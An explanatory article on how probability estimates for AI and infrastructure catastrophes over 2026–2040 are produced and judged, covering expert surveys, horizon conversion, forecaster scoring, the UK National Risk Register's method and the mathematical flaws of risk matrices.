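# Probability estimates for AI and infrastructure catastrophes, 2026–2040: how they are made and how reliable they are

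## What a probability of catastrophe says

A probability of catastrophe is a measure of how strongly a person or group expects a certain kind of disaster within a certain period. It is a number between 0 and 1, usually written as a percentage. Governments publish these estimates for power failures, pandemics and cyber attacks so that emergency services and companies know what to prepare for. Researchers and forecasters also publish them for disasters caused by artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Most of these events have never happened on the scale in question, so nobody can estimate their probability just by counting past cases, and the published estimates differ enormously.

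Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that a panel of AI experts gave a mean probability of 21.5% to catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030. For comparison, they cite forecasting tournaments that put the probability of a catastrophe by the same year at 0.01–0.35%. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers, who gave a median probability of 10% to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

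Extinction is a kind of catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than catastrophe. Yet the researchers' 10% for extinction is between 30 and 1,000 times the tournaments' figure for catastrophe. Much of this contradiction arises because the two numbers are probabilities of different things. An estimate has a definite meaning only once its author has specified the event, the threshold of harm, the horizon (the period within which the event must happen) and the conditions assumed.

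### The four parts of an estimate

The event being estimated is often vaguer than it looks. "P(doom)", the usual shorthand for the probability that AI ends in disaster for humanity, can refer to extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, as Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. The AI Impacts question covers either extinction or disempowerment. A respondent who rules out extinction but expects permanent disempowerment could therefore answer 90%, and a newspaper could misreport that as a 90% chance of extinction.

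Small differences in wording can shift a forecast by decades. In the same survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Their even-odds date for the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, was 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey have no clear explanation for the 56-year gap, though differing definitions may account for part of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects as a known weakness of expert surveys.

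The threshold is how much harm an event must cause to count as a catastrophe. The expert panel counted an event as catastrophic if it caused more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Saeri and colleagues concede that some experts may have thought mainly of one kind of harm, and that the three levels may not be equivalent. The tournaments set the threshold at 800 million deaths, roughly a tenth of humanity. Grey and Segerie use about the same threshold for "catastrophic" and reserve "existential" for harm from which humanity never recovers.

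The period an estimate covers is easily misreported or left out. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. The body of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives his horizon as the next decade, while the summary at the top gives it as "this decade". The first period ends in 2036 and the second around 2030. The AI Impacts question has no end date at all. Other estimates cover the time between two milestones instead of two dates. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The example gives a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control between the point when an AI fully automates software engineering and the point when AI outdoes top experts at virtually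 every cognitive task. That period lasts about 1.5 years if development proceeds at full speed.

"At full speed" is a condition, the part of an estimate that readers most often lose. The panel's 21.5% assumes that companies and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards; with "pragmatic" safeguards the same experts gave 12%. Neither number is a plain forecast of what will happen by 2030. To get one, a reader has to add a probability for the condition C itself:

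P(event) = P(event, given C) × P(C) + P(event, given not C) × P(not C)

Someone who accepts both of the panel's estimates and thinks the safeguards have a 50% chance of arriving should put the probability at 0.5 × 21.5% + 0.5 × 12%, or about 17%.

A probability estimate can depend on a condition that appears only in parentheses in the question. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people attending a talk at Harvard the AI Impacts extinction question, but added that respondents should assume AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Before the talk, the median answer fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The added condition may have raised the answers, but the audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they picked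 from ranges instead of writing a number, and more than two years had passed since the researchers were surveyed. Kestin and Soares name all of these as possible causes, but their data aren't enough to separate the effects.

The three opening figures cover different events. One covers a million deaths or a large financial loss by 2030 without new safeguards, another covers 800 million deaths by 2030, and the third covers extinction or disempowerment at any time. The figures are compatible, but the people who gave them may still disagree. Different groups answered different questions, so the gap between the figures may come partly from wording and partly from real disagreement.

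### Frequency and degree of belief

"Probability" can mean either a frequency or a degree of belief, which is called a subjective probability. A frequency is the share of cases in which something happens. If a type of transformer fails 3 times in 1,000 transformer-years, its failure frequency is 0.3% a year, and anyone who counts the same records will get the same answer. The standard way to measure a subjective probability is to ask whether you would rather win a prize if the event happens or if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is red. If you have no preference when 10 of the balls are red, your probability for the event is 10%.

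The probability of a one-off event can only be subjective. AI will either cause human extinction or not, so the frequency is 0 or 1 and can be known only afterwards. Forecasters can instead use the frequency of similar cases, which is often sensible for infrastructure. Britain's planners, for example, drew on the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal when they updated their own assessment of a national power outage. But someone has to judge which countries, grids and years count as similar, so the resulting probability is still subjective, even though it draws on data.

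Estimates for AI have much less data behind them. Saeri and colleagues describe their panel's figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. Grey and Segerie note that no standard method exists for calculating P(doom). The public estimates they collect from other people's lists range from 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Adding respondents does not turn such estimates into calibrated frequencies. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a study that put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their agreement on a figure may reveal something about the text they learned from, but it adds no observations of AI catastrophes.

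Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", and also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. These statements are consistent, because a person can hold a degree of belief without having a method for arriving at it. But readers can't treat his 10% like the transformer's 0.3%, because it doesn't come from such a method.

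### Converting between horizons

Figures with different horizons need converting before anyone compares them. Let p be the probability that an event happens in any one year. Suppose that p is the same every year, and that the years are independent, so that a quiet year makes the next one neither safer nor more dangerous. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − p, and the chance of getting through T years is that number multiplied by itself T times. What remains is the chance that the event happens at least once:

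P(T) = 1 − (1 − p)^T

Run backwards, the formula turns a probability P over T years into an annual one: p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a catastrophic pandemic a 5–25% likelihood over five years, the period it uses for non-malicious risks. The equivalent annual probability is 1 − 0.95^(1/5) to 1 − 0.75^(1/5), or about 1.0–5.6%. The years 2026–2040 make three five-year periods, so the chance of at least one such pandemic by the end of 2040 is 1 − 0.95³ to 1 − 0.75³, or about 14–58%. Multiplying the five-year likelihood by three would give 15–75%, which is nearly right at the lower end but about 17 percentage points too high at the upper end.

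For malicious risks such as cyber attacks the register's horizon is two years, and the same band then implies something quite different:

| Published likelihood | Per year | Over the fifteen years 2026–2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% in five years | 1.0% | 14% |
| 25% in five years | 5.6% | 58% |
| 5% in two years | 2.5% | 32% |
| 25% in two years | 13.4% | 88% |

The last two rows are somewhat doubtful because they assume a constant rate. The UK government uses the shorter window because malicious threats can change much more quickly.

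The assumption is even weaker for AI. Gan uses a hazard rate, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens now given that it hasn't happened yet. If the hazards over a period add up to H, the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. This method doesn't require a constant rate, because the monthly hazards can be added whether or not they are equal.

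Suppose the hazard is 0.01 in the first year. If it stays there, the probability of a catastrophe over fifteen years is about 14%. If it grows by a quarter each year, the probability is about 67%, and if it shrinks by a quarter each year, about 4%. The first-year hazard is the same in all three cases, so an estimate for 2026 alone doesn't determine the probability by 2040.

There is no reason to expect the rate of catastrophe to be the same in 2027 and 2037, since some factors would raise it and others would lower it. Gan takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom a distinction between state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and step hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger model with unknown properties. State hazard builds up over time, while step hazard builds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes, so a year of fast progress contains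 more step hazard than a year of slow progress. In Gan's account, more capable models are also more dangerous to operate, but safety research lowers the danger of every model that follows.

The independence assumption also fails, though less obviously. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI catastrophe is impossible and a 50% chance that it has a 20% probability every year. Her probability for the coming year is 10%, which the formula turns into 79% over fifteen years. But her actual fifteen-year probability is half of 1 − 0.8^15, or about 48%, and it can't exceed 50% over any period. Each year without a catastrophe is evidence that catastrophe is impossible, so the years aren't independent given what she knows. Since much of the disagreement about AI is over whether the danger exists at all, using the formula to extend a short-range estimate will often overstate the long-range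 probability, even if the danger itself never changes.

### Judging a forecaster

A single outcome can prove a probability forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%, but a large set of forecasts can be checked against what happened. A forecaster is calibrated if her probabilities match how often the events occur, so that about one in ten of the events she gives a 10% chance happens. The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

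Imagine 100 possible power failures, of which 10 happen. Four forecasters have given probabilities in advance:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% for all 100 | Yes | 0.090 |
| Ben | 40% for 20 failures, of which 8 happen; 2.5% for the other 80, of which 2 happen | Yes | 0.0675 |
| Carla | 80% for the same 20; 0% for the other 80 | No | 0.100 |
| David | 0% for all 100 | No | 0.100 |

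Anna quotes the base rate, the overall share of such events that happen, for every case. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide where to send the generators. Ben is just as well calibrated, but he also separates dangerous cases from safe ones, so his score is better. Carla picks out the same 20 cases as Ben, but she is so overconfident that her score loses the advantage this would have given her.

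David always gives failure a 0% chance, yet he scores only slightly worse than Anna. The difference nearly vanishes with rarer events. If 1 event in 100 happens, a forecaster who always says 0% scores 0.0100, and one who always quotes the base rate scores 0.0099. Scores of this kind can distinguish a good forecaster of rare disasters from a complacent one only after a great many questions have been resolved.

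For the largest risks, those questions don't exist. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this a domain with "slow accuracy feedback". Suppose one person gives an AI catastrophe by 2040 a probability of 10%, another gives it 1%, and no catastrophe happens. The first person gave that outcome a probability of 90% and the second gave it 99%, so the result favours the second by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

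### Expected loss

Planners usually want to know an event's expected loss as well as its probability. Expected loss is probability multiplied by loss, so a 10% chance of losing $100 billion and a 0.1% chance of losing $10 trillion both have an expected loss of $10 billion. If a risk has several possible outcomes, its expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Saeri and colleagues note that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, recommends setting priorities by expected loss.

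The tournaments' estimates of 0.01–0.35% are far lower than the panel's 21.5%, but multiplied by 800 million deaths, they give between 80,000 and 2.8 million expected deaths by 2030. This is a minimum, since the category begins at 800 million deaths. The panel's figure gives no minimum number of deaths, because a $100 billion loss in which nobody died could also count as "catastrophic".

The answer depends heavily on the probability, and for extreme losses an error of a factor of ten in the probability is an error of a factor of ten in the expected loss. So it matters where the number came from. There are five main ways of producing one:

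- Officials score each risk for likelihood and impact in a national register, and often plot the scores on a grid.
- Researchers ask specialists, in a single survey or over several rounds.
- Forecasters compete or argue in tournaments, and organisers combine their answers into one probability.
- Modellers break a scenario into steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps.
- Analysts extrapolate from past failures of power grids, networks and other infrastructure.

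## How national risk registers score likelihood and impact

A national risk register is a government's public list of emergencies that could hit the country. Each entry has one score for likelihood and another for harm. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. It has 95 entries, and its main readers are people who write emergency plans for businesses, charities and public services.

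Entry 25a, a national power outage, is a good example of how the procedure works because officials had to assign a likelihood to something that has never happened in Great Britain.

### Scoring a national power outage

Each risk belongs to a government department, which describes the event, scores it and leads the preparations. The UK government assigns the outage to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which would work with the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that runs the grid, to restore supply. Every other department would deal with the effects on its own sector, such as hospitals or schools.

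The department starts by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In its guide to the 2026 register, the UK government describes a total grid failure in which everyone without a backup generator loses power instantly and without warning. Water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications then fail in quick succession. The harm depends largely on how long the failure lasts. NESO must be able to restore all national demand within five days, but nobody has ever had to restart the whole British grid.

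Next comes the likelihood. In the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which accompanied the 2023 edition, likelihood means the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the assessment period (five years for an accidental outage, two for an attack). For an accidental outage, the department works out a percentage from data, models and expert analysis, and the percentage falls into one of five bands. The last column of this table converts each band from five years to the fifteen years 2026–2040, assuming a constant rate:

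| Score | Likelihood in five years | Over 2026–2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.6–3% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 3–14% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 14–58% |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 58% |

Officials have no British outage to count, so they look at foreign ones. The 2023 entry, the Cabinet Office's *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)*, mentions a 2019 case in South America, and the 2026 edition includes lessons from the blackout in Spain and Portugal. But a foreign blackout is evidence about Britain only to the extent that the two grids are alike. NESO reviewed the Iberian blackout and traced it to a complicated cascade of events and voltage problems rather than a single failure. In the UK government's *NESO’s North Hyde report*, a response to an inquiry into a substation outage, ministers concluded from NESO's review that Britain's system is highly resilient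 to those factors and that the likelihood of a total failure "remains low".

That may well be right, but an outside estimate would be more convincing than this reassurance, which comes from the grid's operator and the government responsible for it.

The outage is below the 5–25% band on the published matrix, so its likelihood is under 5% in five years. A "low" rating can therefore mean a chance of up to roughly one in seven by the end of 2040.

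The department then scores the impact from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. These become one overall score. The Cabinet Office wrote in 2023 that it "combined" the seven, while according to the 2026 guide, the most severe consequences drive the overall score. Neither description includes a formula, and different formulas can give very different results. Suppose an outage scored 5 for essential services, 5 for the economy, 4 for welfare, 3 for behaviour, 3 for security, 1 for the environment and 0 for international relations. Taking the average would give 3, or "moderate" on the register's scale, while taking the highest score would give 5, or "catastrophic", which is the score in the actual entry.

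Finally, panels of specialists from industry, universities, charities and government review the entry. Each panel has an independent chair, according to the Cabinet Office's progress report on emergency preparations, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The panels correct missing or unclear information, point out uncertainties and resolve inconsistent impact scores. As far as the published procedure shows, they don't give their own probability before seeing the department's. People tend to stay close to a number they have seen, so such a panel is better at catching mistakes than at producing an independent estimate.

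Officials also rate their confidence in each score. The 2023 register shows the uncertainty as lines extending from the dot on the matrix, so a plan that copies only the dot omits it. For a digital outage, one of the new risks in 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives a likelihood from 1% to more than 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. That range covers three of the five likelihood bands and three of the five impact levels, or 9 of the matrix's 25 cells.

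### Attacks and averages

The likelihood of an attack depends on people's decisions, so the Cabinet Office uses a different method. Officials assess whether a hostile state or group intends to attack, whether it has the capability, and how vulnerable the target is. They convert these assessments into a single percentage using the intelligence services' "yardstick", a scale that attaches percentages to phrases such as "highly unlikely". With a single percentage, they can plot an attack on the same matrix as a flood.

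The Cabinet Office writes that it balances intent against capability and vulnerability, but doesn't give the arithmetic. The obvious way to do it is to multiply:

P(successful attack) = P(attempt) × P(attacker is capable, given an attempt) × P(defences fail, given a capable attacker)

With invented values of 40%, 50% and 20%, the product is 4%, which falls in the 1–5% band. If officials have underestimated each value by a fifth, an error that would not look alarming by itself, the true values are 50%, 62.5% and 25%, and their product is 7.8%, one band higher.

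The three quantities also affect one another. A state has more reason to attack a grid it discovers is badly defended, and strong defences may deter a capable attacker. If separate teams estimate intent and vulnerability without knowing each other's assumptions, multiplying their estimates will give the wrong result, even if both teams are competent.

An attack could cause the same national blackout as an accident. The Cabinet Office's 2023 register includes a *Cyber attack* entry, in which hackers disable the systems that run the transmission network, but the entry has no score of its own on the public matrix. The government groups its most sensitive risks by theme and plots each group's average, so that it can publish some information without helping attackers. The average may not describe any scenario in the group. For example, two scenarios with likelihood scores of 2 and 4 would appear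 as a single dot at 3.

Nobody outside government can work out the total chance of a national power outage from the 2023 edition, because it gives a five-year likelihood for an accidental outage but includes an outage caused by a cyber attack only in a two-year average. The total matters to a hospital, for example, because it needs the same backup generator in both cases.

### What changed in 2026

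The government raised the impact rating of "water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water" (entry 38) to catastrophic. Its likelihood is 5–25%, which puts it in the same cell of the risk matrix as a pandemic. The Cabinet Office's 2023 entry described the failure of one or more treatment works in a single region. In the 2026 guide, the government warns that outages affecting hundreds of thousands of customers, or lasting weeks or months, could overwhelm the usual response of tankers and bottled water, and that it might have to consider evacuation.

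The register attributes the higher score to further analysis, which indicated much more serious effects on essential services than expected. It doesn't claim that the water network has become more fragile. A score can rise because officials have learned more about an existing danger, so a higher score in a new edition doesn't necessarily mean that the country has become more dangerous.

"Digital resilience failure" (entry 42) is new. It draws on the IT outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Data infrastructure has two new entries, one for a cyber attack and one for disruption (entry 41). Entries 41 and 42 both have a likelihood of 5–25% and a "significant" impact, one level below catastrophic. A cyber attack on water infrastructure also has its own entry for the first time.

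The government's guide labels the 5–25% band "High". *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from the business continuity organisation BCI, follows that label and says that a pandemic and a water failure both have "a high likelihood of occurring". Infosecurity Magazine calls the same band "highly unlikely". Both phrases have some official basis, since the first compares the risk with others in the register and the second resembles the vocabulary of the intelligence yardstick. A water company needs the percentage to know that the government sees a 75–95% chance of a risk in this band not occurring in the next five years.

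The register doesn't give a combined probability for several risks, but readers can calculate one. The cell for 5–25% and "significant" holds six non-malicious entries: accidental disruption to space services, disruption to data infrastructure, digital resilience failure, severe space weather, low temperatures and snow, and an outbreak of an emerging infectious disease. If they were independent, the chance of at least one within five years would be between 1 − 0.95⁶ and 1 − 0.75⁶, or about 26–82%. They aren't fully independent, because severe space weather can disrupt satellites, and overlaps of that kind lower the figure. Someone could compare such a range with what happens over several editions, but the bands are so wide that nearly any sequence of events would fit.

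Dependence matters even more for the outage. Suppose the chance of a national power outage is 4% and the chance of a catastrophic water failure is 15%. The outage scenario includes the rapid failure of water supplies, so the chance of both together is close to 4%. A planner who treated them as independent would get 0.6%, which is too low by a factor of nearly seven. The 2026 register has eight linked scenarios alongside its 87 standalone risks. In the parliamentary answer *National Security*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) added that policymakers are encouraged to look for linked and compound risks at every update.

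### AI as a chronic risk

AI does not appear on the matrix because the UK government classes it as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antibiotic resistance. Chronic risks gradually damage the economy, security or way of life over many years, while acute risks are events that happen at a definite time and need an emergency response. The government scores the impact of acute risks from 1 to 5 and assesses chronic risks by a separate method in the Chronic Risks Analysis, first published in July 2025.

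The Cabinet Office included chronic problems in the 2020 register but left them out of the 2023 one, because the classified assessment no longer covered them. The register is for people who prepare emergency responses, and an ambulance service can't do much about a slow loss of public trust caused by deepfakes. In 2023 the Cabinet Office thought that chronic problems usually call for changes of strategy or policy.

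AI still influences the scores of other risks. When departments update an entry, they have to show how chronic risks affect it. The government gives the example of cyber attacks, which AI can automate, speed up and make possible for less skilled attackers. In the method for attacks, this would mean a higher value for capability. But readers can't see how much of a cyber attack's likelihood comes from AI. They may not even see an increase, because if AI raised the chance of an attack from 8% to 20%, its score would still be 4.

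The gap is larger for events in which AI would be the main cause, such as a system that its operators can no longer control. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, which reproduces a ministerial answer from February 2026, shows that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register that includes loss-of-control scenarios. But the national register gives no likelihood for any of them, so a company or council that relies on it has no number to plan with.

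Classifying all AI risks as chronic is also hard to reconcile with the government's own definitions. A loss of control could be sudden and require an emergency response within hours, which would make it an acute risk. The Cabinet Office acknowledged in 2023 that AI's implications span both categories. It could split AI risks between them, as it does for infectious disease, where it classifies antibiotic resistance as chronic and a pandemic as acute.

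A better defence of the omission is that officials might not know which band to choose. The expert panel in the previous section gave catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance by 2030, which would score 4. The tournaments' 0.01–0.35% for a much deadlier catastrophe would score 1 or 2. The different definitions explain some of that gap, but a department would still have to write one scenario and defend one score. It could find credible support for almost any score.

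Officials also make public forecasts about AI in other forms. Richard Horne, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, warned that Britain will likely face AI cyber attacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028 (Boston 25 News, *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*). His warning gives a date but no threshold of harm. In December 2025, an attack on Poland's grid could have cut off 500,000 people if it had succeeded. The wording of Horne's forecast suggests that a similar failed attack on Britain, carried out with AI, would make it come true, but emergency planners mainly care about attacks that succeed.

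### Whoever chooses the scenario largely sets the score

A short power cut is likelier than a long one, and a regional failure is likelier than a national one. So the likelihood score depends on which version of the event the department decides to describe. Here is an invented example, with three scenarios for the same outage risk:

| Power is off for at least | Chance in five years | Likelihood score | Cost | Chance × cost |
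|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 20% | 4 | £5 billion | £1.0 billion |
| Three days | 4% | 3 | £20 billion | £0.8 billion |
| Seven days | 0.8% | 2 | £150 billion | £1.2 billion |

All the rows use the same grid. A department could correctly report a 4, a 3 or a 2, depending on the scenario it chose.

A single row also leaves out most of the expected loss. The chance of an outage lasting one to three days is 20% − 4% = 16%, and the chance of one lasting three to seven days is 4% − 0.8% = 3.2%. If there is at most one outage in the period, and each is counted at the lowest cost for its length, the expected loss is 16% × £5 billion + 3.2% × £20 billion + 0.8% × £150 billion, or about £2.6 billion. That is more than twice the expected loss from any single scenario.

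The phrase "reasonable worst case" tells a department to choose the most harmful scenario that isn't highly unlikely, but the department must still decide what counts as highly unlikely before it can tell which row to use. If every department drew the line at a 1% chance in five years, nearly every scenario would have a likelihood of about 1%, and readers couldn't use the scores to tell which risks are more probable. If departments draw the line in different places, the scores differ partly for that reason. I don't see how using a single scenario per risk can avoid this problem, since the department uses likelihood to choose the scenario and then reports the likelihood of what it chose.

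The Cabinet Office acknowledges that, before Covid-19, the UK government had based its reasonable worst case for a pandemic on influenza. Government planners now consider all five routes by which a disease can spread. The government has also accepted that it was not as prepared for Covid-19 as it should have been.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 1 report of July 2024 criticised the government's reliance on a single reasonable worst case. It recommended instead assessing a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, including the ways in which different emergencies could make one another worse. The Royal Academy of Engineering had already recommended a range of scenarios for each risk in its review of the method for the Cabinet Office.

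The UK register gives some risks more than one scenario. Flooding has three, for coasts, rivers and surface water. Electricity failure has two, and the milder one in the 2023 edition was *Regional failure of the electricity network*. Storms Arwen and Eunice caused smaller failures of this kind in Britain in 2021–22. The Cabinet Office adds a scenario when the impact or the planning would be substantially different. It is reviewing the whole method, partly so that it can consider multiple scenarios, and plans to make changes from 2027, so the 2026 scores use the older method.

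The Inquiry also wanted the Cabinet Office to take over from lead departments in emergencies that affect the whole country. The UK government kept the lead departments, arguing that they have the expertise and contacts in their sectors, and that duplicating their work at the centre would make it unclear who was responsible. It did give the Cabinet Office a stronger role, and it has promised independent panels to examine its preparations for the largest emergencies. Those panels will test whether the plans are good enough, which is separate from checking whether the likelihood estimates are accurate.

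### A planning tool with percentages in it

The UK government's answer to much of this is that the register is a planning tool and is "not intended to be a prediction of future events" (Cabinet Office press release for the 2026 edition, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*). The government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition*, which covers health emergencies over five years, also uses reasonable worst-case scenarios and has a similar disclaimer.

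The register's scenarios can be useful for planning even if they never happen. The pandemic scenario has half the population falling ill, though the guide to the register notes that the share could be higher or lower. Planners need a definite figure to decide how many beds or generators to buy. Officials also use the scenarios to check the country's preparations across 23 capabilities that an emergency response might need.

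The disclaimer is less convincing for the likelihoods. "A 5–25% chance of happening at least once in five years" is a subjective probability with an event and a horizon, whatever the document's purpose. The government uses likelihood and impact together to identify the most significant risks. If the percentages are badly wrong, the list is wrong too, and money and attention may go to the wrong emergencies.

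## What goes wrong when scores are combined in a risk matrix

Even if every percentage in a register is right, the list of priorities can be wrong. A risk matrix is a grid of likelihood against impact, and planners combine the two scores in one of two ways. Sometimes the designer colours the cells in advance, typically green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high, and each risk takes the colour of its cell. Otherwise, planners calculate a number from the two scores and rank the risks by it. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, finds that they usually multiply the scores, though there is no agreed rule. The UK government doesn't publish the multiplied scores for its register, but anyone who uses the register can calculate them.

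### Multiplying ranks

Suppose a loss of £1–10 billion scores 3 for impact. Risk A has a 6% chance of happening in five years and would cost £1.1 billion. On the UK's likelihood scale, 5–25% scores 4, so A's combined score is 4 × 3 = 12. Risk B has a 4.9% chance of happening in the same period and would cost £9 billion. Its likelihood scores 3, so its combined score is 3 × 3 = 9, and a planner who ranks risks by score would deal with A first. But A's expected loss is 6% × £1.1 billion = £66 million, while B's is 4.9% × £9 billion = £441 million, nearly seven times as much.

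The two probabilities are close but fall on either side of the 5% boundary, while both losses fall in the same band even though B's is eight times A's. If the designer had drawn the boundary at 4%, A and B would have tied at 12 with no change in either risk. A planner who especially fears large losses has even more reason to start with B.

The impact score in this example is an assumption. Infosecurity Magazine reports that "moderate" (3) on the UK register means a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons* reports that "catastrophic" (5) meant tens of billions in the 2023 edition. A cost of £1–10 billion would therefore probably score 4, and the products would be 16 and 12, with the same mistake.

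Multiplication also causes an error of its own. Each likelihood band on the UK scale is about five times higher than the last, so the score works roughly like a logarithm: it counts how many times to multiply by five. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

log(probability × loss) = log(probability) + log(loss)

If the impact bands, like the likelihood bands, grew by a factor of five at each step, a risk with scores of 1 and 5 would have about the same expected loss as one with scores of 3 and 3. Adding the scores correctly gives both risks a 6, but multiplying them gives 5 and 9. Multiplication therefore underrates risks whose two scores are far apart, especially rare catastrophes, which have the lowest likelihood score and the highest impact score.

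People who use these matrices don't always know whether they are adding or multiplying the scores. Wall describes a US Army matrix as multiplying weighted scores, but the numbers in its cells are weighted sums. For example, "almost certain" (5) and "negligible" (1) give 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6.

When risks are ranked by multiplying their scores, the order can depend on which end of the scale is worst. Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel examined 30 petroleum-industry papers that promoted risk matrices as good practice. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a digest of their study, reports that 25 of the papers gave the worst risks the highest scores and five gave them the lowest. On five-point scales where 5 is worst, a rare catastrophe might score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and a milder risk 2 and 3. Their products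 are 5 and 6, so the milder risk ranks first. If 1 is worst instead, the catastrophe scores 5 and 1, and the milder risk 4 and 3. The products are then 5 and 12, and the catastrophe ranks first because lower numbers now mean greater risk.

Thomas and his colleagues also changed the width of the bands. They found that a small change could reorder the risks substantially in most of the scoring systems they tried. Because they define risk as expected loss, their results show that matrices rank expected losses badly. The researchers didn't measure how much money companies have lost by using matrices.

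### Cox's results

The best-known critique, risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), shows that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many of the other pairs get the same rating rather than the wrong order, so the planner has to guess which hazard poses the greater risk.

Cox also asked which ways of colouring a matrix avoid the worst errors. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the proofs. In them, probability and impact both run from 0 to 1, and risk is their product. Cox's minimum requirement, which he calls weak consistency, is that every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.

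Under this requirement, a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. Points of equal risk form a downward-sloping curve, because a higher impact must be offset by a lower probability. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so a curve through the middle of a shared edge leaves part of the green cell above it, at higher risk, and part of the red cell below it, at lower risk. Red cells also cannot be in the lowest likelihood band or the lowest impact band, because those bands reach down to zero and so include points with no risk.

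Cox adds two more conditions. A steady rise in both probability and impact must not take a risk from green to red without passing through a colour in between, and equal risks should get the same colour at the extremes. Only one three-colour design for a 3×3 matrix meets these conditions: the lowest row and column are green, the top right cell is red and the remaining three are yellow. With equal bands on scales from 0 to 1, no green risk can exceed 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 and no red risk can be below 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so red and green never overlap. Yellow and green still overlap, however. A risk with a probability and impact of 0.35 each is yellow, with a product of about 0.12, while one with a probability of 0.33 and an impact of 0.99 is green, with a product of about 0.33.

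The rule about the lowest band works poorly for extreme events. The UK's lowest likelihood band, "under 0.2%", includes probabilities down to zero, so a consistent matrix couldn't colour anything in it red. Real losses also have no natural maximum, whereas Cox caps them at 1. The lowest of the tournament estimates cited earlier, a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 800 million people, implies 80,000 expected deaths. Multiplying its likelihood score of 1 by its impact score of 5 would give 5, the same as for a "minor" event with a likelihood above 25%.

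Cox's most quoted result is that a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that a planner would do better by choosing at random. This can happen when probability and impact are negatively correlated, so that more harmful events are less likely. Suppose probability = 0.75 − impact, and a 2×2 matrix divides both axes at 0.5. An event with impact 0.35 has probability 0.40. Both are low, so the matrix rates the event "low", and its risk (probability × impact) is 0.14. An event with impact 0.10 has probability 0.65, which is high, so the matrix rates it "medium", but its risk is only 0.065.

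The same thing happens with every such pair, because all the "low" events have risks of at least 0.125 and all the "medium" ones have risks below that. Someone who relied on the matrix to decide whether a "low" or a "medium" event was more serious would always be wrong, and would do worse than someone who tossed a coin.

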